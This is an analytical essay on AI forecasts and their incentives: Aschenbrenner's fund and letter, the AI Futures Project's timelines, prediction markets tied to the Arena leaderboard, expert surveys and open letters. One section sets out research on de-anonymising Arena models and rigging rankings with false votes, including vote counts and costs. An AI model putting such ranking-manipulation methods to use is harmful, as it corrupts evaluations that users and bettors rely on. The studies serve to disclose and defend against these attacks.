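Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, defined AGI more clearly. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting AGI by 2027. According to 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), he meant a system that could fully automate his and his friends' work. He assumed that computing power and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2, so together they would make AI training ten times as effective every year.

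He then started an investment fund with the same name. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it launched in November 2024 with just over $100 million and passed $4 billion by the start of 2026. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a portfolio of data-centre operators, memory-chip makers and power suppliers, reportedly with about four dollars invested for every dollar of investors' money. At that ratio, a 10% fall in the portfolio costs investors 40% of their money. The fund also bet against software companies such as Adobe.

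In July 2026 the AI shares fell and the software shares rose. Banks demanded more cash, and the fund sold most of its public shares to Citadel, a larger investment firm, at a discount of about 10%. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that the fund's assets peaked at $45 billion and were about $10 billion after the sale.

In his letter to investors of November 24, Aschenbrenner reported a 65% loss for the third quarter but a gain of 88.5% for the year through September. The two figures are consistent because the fund had returned 439% in the first half of the year, which turns $100 into $539, and losing 65% of that leaves about $189. But an investor who joined at the end of June would have had $35 left from each $100. If the fund grew from about $4 billion to $45 billion, a 439% return accounts for only about half of the peak, so a lot of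 money probably arrived during the boom, and the 88.5% gain, though accurate, doesn't describe what happened to those who invested then.

*On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the journalist Stephen Witt, who credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget by 2027, that Chinese spies would target AI companies, that AI would hurt traditional software firms, and that it would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. The deadline for his central prediction, AGI by 2027, is still a year away.

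The fund's results are weak evidence about that prediction, because Aschenbrenner could be right about AI and still lose his investors' money, or be wrong and make them money. The fund made money because the prices of particular shares rose, and it nearly collapsed because it had borrowed too much when they fell. According to 虎嗅网, the shares it had sold jumped by between 15% and 29% about a day later.

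The new letter is bolder than the essay. In 2024 he had expected superintelligence by 2030, according to Cassidy (2026), in *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?*, and he now expects it in 2028. 凤凰网 lists other forecasts with dates:

- By June 2027, Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development, and by November 95%.
- By the end of 2027, OpenAI and Anthropic together will have annualised revenue above $1 trillion.

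The revenue forecast is a good one to watch, because it has a number and a date, and companies that sell shares to the public must publish audited accounts. It is also far from the consensus among professional investors, who generally expect Anthropic to reach between $120 billion and $200 billion by then. The automation forecast is weaker, since Anthropic would be the one measuring the result. Aschenbrenner also admits that he assumed the curve behind the automation forecast rather than fitting it to data.

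Aschenbrenner has a lot to gain if people believe him. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* estimates his fund's stake in Anthropic at $5 billion, out of a little over $10 billion under management, and reports that he is considering raising more money in 2027. His wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that he told investors the fund might move some of its money out of Anthropic, though he remained very positive about the company at its offering price.

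Aschenbrenner partly resembles the investor in Gao and Lu's model, who publishes what he knows after taking a position. Other investors had followed his trades closely. But he wrote this letter for his own investors, and *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that a stock analyst posted it online. There is no public evidence that he wanted it to leak. He also held the same views before he had a fund, which suggests that his beliefs led to his investments.

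### An investor on the other side

Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, is the best-known investor to have bet against the AI boom. In November 2025 his firm disclosed options that would gain value if shares fell in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, or Palantir, a software company. The same month he launched a paid newsletter, which let him earn money from readers' doubts about AI as well as from falling share prices.

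Burry said that large technology companies were overstating their profits by overestimating how long their AI equipment would last. He forecast that they would understate its depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. If a company spends $6 billion on chips and spreads the cost over six years, it deducts $1 billion a year from its profits. If the chips last only three years, it should deduct $2 billion a year. Nvidia, which also had an interest, disputed his analysis. People can check the forecast by seeing how long companies keep the chips in profitable use, but a fall in AI share prices in the meantime won't show whether he was right.

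Disclosures of investors' positions can also mislead. Press reports valued Burry's Palantir bet at $912 million, the value of the shares that the options covered, but he said the options had cost him $9.2 million. Situational Awareness's reported holdings fell by 92% in the third quarter of 2026, which looked like a retreat from AI. Beren (2026) cautions in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* that it may not have been one. Such filings leave out private stakes like the fund's stake in Anthropic.

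### The AI Futures Project and its changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, keeps a much better record of its forecasts than the chief executives or the investors do. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

The title *AI 2027* implied more confidence in that year than the forecasters had. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that other members of the team, including himself, had later medians. (A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.) Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's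 most likely year, and partly because changing it would have been annoying. In November 2025, after a great many people had read the title, the group added a note to the scenario's website to correct the misunderstanding.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of the model behind the dates. One of its main inputs was METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete half the time. The model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, then *n* doublings take

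$$4 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{1 - 0.9} = 40\,(1 - 0.9^n)\ \text{months}$$

On this curve, ten doublings of the time horizon take 26 months and twenty take 35. An AI that starts with a time horizon a thousandth as long needs ten extra doublings, but reaches the same goal only nine months later. After 40 months the time horizon is infinite, whatever its starting value. The choice of curve therefore determined much of the forecast that readers might have attributed to the data.

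Eli Lifland, who had built much of the model, acknowledged and corrected errors but defended the idea that doublings would speed up. The group replaced the model in December 2025, but the new one still relied on time horizons to estimate when AI would fully automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that this method had "huge weaknesses", including that people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve and that no one knew what time horizon would be enough for full automation. They added two other inputs, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

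The group's forecasts have moved in both directions:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, with medians of 2028 or later |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AI that fully automates coding is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median for the same milestone is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | He gives even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive before 2029 |
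| November 2026 | All of the update's authors expect such AI researchers in 2027 |

The rows are hard to compare because their milestones differ, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the later updates at least explain each change. A group that only wanted to alarm people would be unlikely to have moved its dates later, as this one did in 2025.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own group's forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. Averaging the same predictions another way gave 75% to 84%, but they chose the lower figure for their headline. In July they revised it to about 75% as more data came in. A critic objected on the blog Second Thoughts that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that AI's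 boost to research was only 17% of what the group had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

### November's sudden shortening

On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This forecast is specific enough to be scored. An author who says 65% will have a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.12 if it happens and 0.42 if it doesn't, and one who says 35% will have the reverse.

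The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate, five days earlier, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's help alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. In August, the chance of a factor that high by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. After METR's estimate, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In half of those, AI able to replace the best researchers arrives by February 2027. Adding an estimate of 1.2 for May pushes the date back, because it implies slower growth in AI's contribution. The group's simpler methods mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

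The figure of 1.7 is much less certain than this procedure makes it look. METR thought the overall speed-up could plausibly be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If AI caused 80% of the increase in each case, other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.06 times the old rate in the low case and 1.4 times in the high case. AI's help would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.2 (1.3/1.06) or about 2.1 (3/1.4). If the true figure was 1.2, there was much less reason to shorten the forecast. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent and that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

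Most of the evidence comes from developers, especially Anthropic. One of METR's methods uses Anthropic's internal records, another extends Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research AI has automated, and a third uses self-reported estimates of how much AI speeds up work. The researchers added their own judgement and modelling, but an error in Anthropic's figures would affect several of their methods.

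It would also carry over into Aschenbrenner's letter. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) lists his main evidence: Anthropic's report that its agents now work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, similar figures from OpenAI, and the same METR study. Aschenbrenner concludes from these that 2027 will bring roughly three years' worth of progress. An official who hears similar dates from Anthropic, the AI Futures Project and a hedge fund may think three independent sources agree, when all three depend heavily on one company's records.

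The AI Futures Project is funded entirely by charitable donations and grants, according to the wiki profile *AI Futures Project*, so it doesn't need a rising share price. But it does want to influence policy. The November update calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and a forecast of 2027 makes both seem far more urgent than a forecast of 2035 would. Donors who worry about AI may also give more when the date is close. The group could make the forecast easier to judge by publishing what its model predicts if AI's contribution is 1.2 instead of 1.7.

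## Prediction markets that settle on an AI leaderboard

Prediction markets have two advantages over forecasts from investors and campaigners. Traders lose money when they are wrong, and the exchange states in advance how the question will be decided. Two large exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, take bets every month on who has the best AI model. These bets pay out according to the Arena's public ranking at a fixed hour, so the odds are a forecast of that ranking rather than an impartial estimate of who leads the field.

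### From a price to a probability

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain 8 cents by buying at 62 cents, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% sells, which pushes it down. Readers take a price of 62 cents as the market's estimate that the event has a 62% chance of happening.

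*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reports that prediction market prices are generally informative. However, a study of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts found that cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply, so an event priced at 3 cents probably has less than a 3% chance. The accuracy comes mostly from about 3% of accounts, whose owners analyse public information faster or better than everyone else. The crowd supplies about 70% of the trading and loses money to them.

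### What the contracts pay for

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) compares the rules and trading volumes on the two exchanges:

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| What a trader picks | A company | A named model |
| When the exchange checks the Arena | Noon Eastern Time on the last day of the month | 10 a.m. Eastern Time on the same day |
| How it breaks a tie in rank | Higher score, then alphabetical order of company names | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
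| Volume in October 2026 | $4.24 million | $97,000 |

Polymarket's monthly volume reached a high of $36.3 million in December 2025. Such totals probably overstate real interest, because about a quarter of the exchange's historical volume was wash trading, in which people trade with themselves, according to one estimate that Macey and Enriques cite.

Both exchanges use the Arena's text ranking without style control. Style control corrects for voters' preference for long or heavily formatted answers, so without it the contracts reward the kind of presentation that helped Meta's customised Llama 4 model. If the Arena's site is down at noon, Polymarket waits for it to come back.

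Tie rules can make a bet depend on a difference in scores that may be due only to chance. Kalshi uses a ranking in which models share a place when their margins of error overlap, because the Arena can't confidently tell them apart. When models tie for first, Kalshi's contract terms, *TOPMODEL*, award the win to the one with the higher score. An older contract, Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, paid nobody who had backed a model if the top two tied.

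On November 24, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking with 1,539 points, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 1,528. If that small lead held, Kalshi would pay $1 on each Carbon contract and nothing on Argon. Polymarket's traders only had to pick a company, and they gave Google a 97.25% chance of having November's "best AI model".

That was a forecast about one website's votes. Kalshi's results show how much those votes can differ from what people think they are betting on. A version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 won every month from February to June 2026. From April, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos, but it couldn't win because the public had no access to it. In July, September and October, none of the models Kalshi listed came first, so any bet on a listed model to win would have lost.

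### Bets by people who may already know

Other contracts settle on when a company releases its next model, a date that hundreds of its employees may know in advance. In December 2025, The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet on OpenAI releasing a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000.

A large, well-timed bet from a new account is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the trader had inside knowledge. Many people guess at release dates, and some will be right. Polymarket's public ledger shows the bet, but not who owns the account or what the owner knew.

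OpenAI has since confirmed that it fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets, according to a February 2026 Wired report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company didn't name the employee or describe the trades. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on OpenAI-related events since March 2023, including the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

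In the largest alleged case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, accuses a Google engineer of using confidential company data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket in late 2025, after risking about $2.75 million. The charges, which remain allegations, concern Google's annual list of popular searches, not AI. But Dubach writes in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the same account had earlier made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0.

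Nobody knows how common insider trading is in these markets. Macey and Enriques cite a study that flagged 967 of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts as likely belonging to insiders. Those accounts together made 1.3% of the profits. The study relied partly on long winning records, so it could easily miss an employee who knows one launch date and bets once.

Companies and exchanges have responded with rules. OpenAI forbids staff from using its confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". In early 2026 both exchanges barred employees from trading contracts tied to their employers. Solflare's contract *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?* also bars Arena staff and anyone with material non-public information.

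Developers' staff may also have that kind of information about the monthly contracts. An employee who sees an unreleased model's private Arena score could learn, before other traders know the model exists, that it will probably take first place.

Inside knowledge can still make the odds more accurate. Suppose the market gives a launch this week a 40% chance, and an employee who knows it will happen buys until the odds reach 90%. When the launch happens, the forecast's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.01 instead of 0.36. Everyone who reads the odds without betting is better informed, but the people who sold to the employee lose money, and the employer loses control of its secret.

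Macey and Enriques conclude that regulators should punish breaches of confidence but otherwise leave well-informed traders alone. They have a good case, because accurate prices are the main benefit these markets offer society. But if ordinary traders come to expect that they are betting against insiders, many will stop, and the skilled analysts who profit from trading against them will have less reason to take part. An insider may also be able to change the outcome. An executive who has bet on a launch date has a reason to keep to it even if the safety tests aren't finished.

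### False votes in simulation

Bettors who can change the ranking don't need inside knowledge to profit. Two research groups studied how votes could change the ranking in 2025, using about 1.7 million past Arena votes to avoid disturbing the live site.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, first tested the Arena's main protection, the anonymity of the models. Because models have recognisable habits, simple software could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy in most cases. The researchers then added false votes for that model to the historical record and recalculated the ranking.

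In a simulated attack, moving the second-placed model to first took 696 false votes. The Arena chooses the models in each battle, so the attacker had to start about 45,000 battles before that model had appeared in enough of them. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 battles. Some of the researchers worked at Google, whose models the Arena ranks, but they reported the weakness to the Arena in August 2024 and helped it improve its defences.

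Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient approach in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. The Arena calculates all scores together, so a vote between two models can slightly affect the position of a third. Min and colleagues report that hundreds of false votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. Their main experiments used 20,000 votes and raised models by about ten places, mostly from the middle or lower part of the table. The results are therefore weaker evidence about first place, which the betting contracts depend on.

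Defences against vote-rigging include requiring voters to log in, limiting how often they can vote, blocking bots, and looking for accounts whose votes differ from everyone else's. Each makes cheating more expensive, but none stops it completely. When Min and colleagues discarded votes that contradicted the models' past records, their simulated attacks still raised the target model by at least six places. Huang and colleagues concede that a rich enough attacker could hire people to vote.

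### What a false first place costs and earns

Whether rigging pays depends on the size of the bet. If a trader buys *N* contracts at price *p*, and false votes raise the chance of winning to *q* at a cost of *C* dollars, then

$$\text{expected profit} = N(q-p) - C$$

The security company Castle gives the example of a vote-buying campaign that raises a contract's chance of paying out from 20% to 70%. If the contracts cost 20 cents each, the trader gains an average of 50 cents per contract, before paying for the votes.

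Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if the Arena had no defences. The trader would then break even with 880 contracts, which cost $176. They estimated that rejecting repeated questions would add about $2.20 to the cost of each action. If that applies to all 45,000 battles, the attack would cost $99,000, and the trader would need 198,000 contracts, which cost $39,600, to break even.

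The four accounts that bet on GPT-5.2 made a little over $3,000 each on average. That would easily cover the cost of the undefended attack but only about 3% of the cost of the defended one. Kalshi's entire October market was too small to supply 198,000 contracts. Kalshi can also ask a member to explain any position above its accountability level of $25,000 per model. Polymarket's December 2025 market might have been large enough, but buying so many contracts would have raised the price and reduced the profit.

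We can't tell from either estimate what an attack would cost today. The simulation covered a period when the two leading models had about 14,500 and 20,100 votes, and the rankings of models with more votes are usually harder to change. The Arena has since strengthened its defences, but Min and colleagues' method might need fewer battles. Most bettors would probably lose money by rigging a well-defended Arena. Developers have more to gain, and $99,000 is very little for a company that expects first place to bring in customers and investment, though getting caught would cost it far more.

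In January 2025 the Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking in this way. Castle, which looked for vulnerable betting markets in 2026, cited only simulations and its own small test of whether models are recognisable. So there appears to be no documented case of vote rigging on the Arena, by bettors or developers. But a small campaign spread across many accounts would be hard to detect.

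### The song that was briefly number one

The closest real parallel is a bet on a music chart. In late June 2026, Kalshi was taking bets on whether the singer Malcolm Todd would have the number one song on Spotify's daily US chart before the end of the month. Traders had put the chance at about 2.5%. Then US streams of his 2024 song "Earrings" rose 70% in a day, and it reached number one.

Caleb Davies, a trader who follows the music charts, called it fraud. *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* (Gil, 2026) reports that Davies has made more than $1 million on the two exchanges, so he had an interest in the outcome of such bets. But Spotify's own investigation supported his claim. The company removed more than 500,000 artificial streams, and the song fell to fourth place.

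By then Kalshi had settled the bets. España (2026), in *The music casino*, reports that people who had backed the song made about 20 times their money. That gain implies a price of about 5 cents, because at 2.5 cents they would have made 40 times their money. Nobody has publicly proved that the people who bought the streams also placed bets, and there is no evidence that Todd or his team were involved.

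Kalshi's Arena contract has the same weakness, because changes the Arena makes after the deadline don't count under its terms. False votes would need to survive only until 10 a.m. on the last day of the month. Castle, whose business gives it a reason to stress the threat from bots, suggests that exchanges delay payment during a fraud review and keep markets small compared with the cost of an attack. Macey and Enriques would go further and stop exchanges from listing contracts whose outcome traders can materially influence. By their definition, the monthly AI contracts look like candidates for exclusion.

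### Questions these markets can answer

The odds are most useful when the answer will be public by a certain date, many people are trading, and few of them can affect the result. Good questions for a market include whether a legislature will pass an AI bill by June and how much revenue a listed AI company will report in its audited accounts. Odds on a release date can also help officials decide when to have testers ready, even if some of their accuracy comes from employees who shouldn't be betting.

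Markets are much less useful for judging how dangerous AI is. Someone who bets on a catastrophe may not survive to collect, and market prices tend to overstate small probabilities. For a contract on whether "the best AI" will cause serious harm, someone would also have to define both terms and decide the result, which brings back the problem of who controls the measurement.

Even a precise question needs enough traders to produce reliable odds. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists $95,000 of trading in total but $38 over one 24-hour period. With so little trading, one person with a few thousand dollars could move the odds, and a newspaper might report the result as the market's collective forecast.

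## Expert surveys and open letters on AI risk

Officials quote surveys of thousands of researchers and open letters signed by Nobel laureates as evidence of what experts think. Both are harder for one person to sway than a thinly traded betting market, but the people who word the questions and statements have a lot of influence over the result, and many of them hold strong views about AI risk.

### The AI Impacts survey

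The often-repeated claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction comes from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group emailed people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and offered each participant $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 18,459 of the email addresses worked and 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%.

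Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as their funders in the October 2025 journal version of their paper. Both organizations fund work on catastrophic risks from AI, and their main donors were early investors in Anthropic.

Every respondent estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, and also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

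| Event | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming machines can one day do every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

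Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The medians also exaggerate the difference, because most people answer in round numbers. The share who said 10% or more was 47% for the broader question and 51% for the narrower one, which was just enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

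Headlines in January 2024 reported the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts concedes in its *FAQ* that this can mislead, because nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction and how much to humans losing power.

### Every task or every job

Wording had its largest effect on the forecast dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

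The gap was 69 years in this survey, 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Only those asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to go.

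The same question about tasks produced different dates depending on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability. Those given a probability and asked for the year put even odds 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those given a year and asked for the probability. Grace and colleagues averaged the results from the two forms because they don't know which is more accurate. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts make further judgement calls when they fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves.

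A campaigner could therefore quote 2047 and a sceptic 2116, and both would be reporting the survey accurately. The earlier date tends to be quoted more often. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists 2047 among the key findings and treats framing as a limitation.

Neither date is a very reliable forecast. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that specialists have often forecast poorly even in their own subjects. The answers also varied so widely that many must be far from the truth, though the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate.

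### Did worried researchers and funders tilt the result?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. The question about "extremely bad" outcomes does require that assumption, but the three extinction questions do not, and their medians were at least as high.

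If many sceptics had declined as Dietterich did, the 5% would be too high. AI Impacts has good evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. The strongest evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who were therefore unlikely to have joined out of concern.

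A survey without these precautions can give badly skewed results. At a public event at Harvard, organisers asked a self-selected audience a slightly altered version of the first extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% before the event, ten times the researchers' figure.

AI Impacts also denies that it had any reason to please its funders. It argues that money for such surveys was easy to find, and that much of it went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that someone tampered with the results, but it doesn't address the choice of subject. Funders who worry about extinction pay for surveys that ask about it, and the answers make news even if everyone involved is honest.

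The most serious doubt is whether people who answer 5% mean anything that precise. In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered in percentages. Others saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers are more used to numbers than the general public. Both points are reasonable, but nobody has run the same experiment on AI researchers. Until someone does, the survey is good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously but poor evidence that the risk is 5%.

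### A survey with the opposite headline

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team thought that asking researchers for probabilities gave them a false authority and hid their other concerns. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, compared with 10.6% about malicious use, 9.9% about misuse and 8.8% about misinformation (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

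One member of the team publicised the result under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The data don't support the title's claim, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of respondents said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two surveys are compatible, and both found that most researchers expect AI to do at least as much good as harm.

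The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers, and whoever chooses the categories can determine which worry ranks first. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives 12.0%, more than any single category in the table, although some answers carried more than one label and some of these worries may have been mild. Merging the misuse categories would produce an even larger group.

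O'Donovan and colleagues' sample is weaker than AI Impacts'. They invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, from 4.3% of the people invited. They also take a position themselves, arguing that policymakers should spend less time on speculative risks.

Experts surveyed by other sponsors report different worries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* focused on governance, and its respondents' top concerns included AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them.

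### The newest panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same group of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers every month, along with members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). Asking the same people each time helps distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who was surveyed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the institute's results for April and May 2026.

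The institute defined AGI as affordable, commercially available AI that beats nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047.

It is easy to misquote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by then is lower:

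$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). Experts put the conditional chance at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

The panel's short-term forecasts were soon out of date. Experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR put Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. The experts also answered six months before METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled.

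The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), presented the answers to one question as if they answered a different one. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute announced as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

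Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, explains why an expected vote share differs from a probability of winning. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning the election could easily be 90%. The institute corrected the report within weeks, after the critic titotal also raised the problem.

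Bouchard's other complaint, which is harder to fix, is that even the "slow" description had AI handling about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and that panellists had no option for stagnation. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's researchers, replied that panellists could choose "slow" as the closest match for anything slower, and that some thought AI had already reached that level. But calling a fairly ambitious future "slow" may well have raised people's expectations.

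### Three letters

Open letters give their organisers even more control, because people can only sign the text or not.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| What people signed | A call for developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | One sentence making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" | A call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
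| Signatories who ran AI companies | Elon Musk (xAI), Emad Mostaque (Stability AI) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | No head of a leading developer at launch |

Both organisers are nonprofits that campaign on AI risk and depend on donors who share their concern. Musk, a past donor to the Future of Life Institute, incorporated xAI the same month as the pause letter, so a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have given his new company time to catch up with OpenAI. He had also been warning about AI for years, so either commercial interest or concern about risk could explain his signature.

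The heads of the leading developers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* because it committed them to so little. It compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war but named no policy, so Altman could sign it without changing anything OpenAI did. Its stated purpose was to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and a short text that people with different politics could sign was a sensible way to do that. The chief executives did not sign a later call for a prohibition.

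The letters reached politicians quickly. In April 2023 a group of European legislators working on the AI Act responded to the pause letter by calling for a global summit on AI. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in her annual address to the European Parliament. She attributed it to leading developers, academics and experts but did not say how many experts disagreed.

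Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the launch of the superintelligence statement, whose mix of royalty, scientists and conservative broadcasters drew other coverage too. The statement came with a poll in which 64% of the Americans surveyed thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

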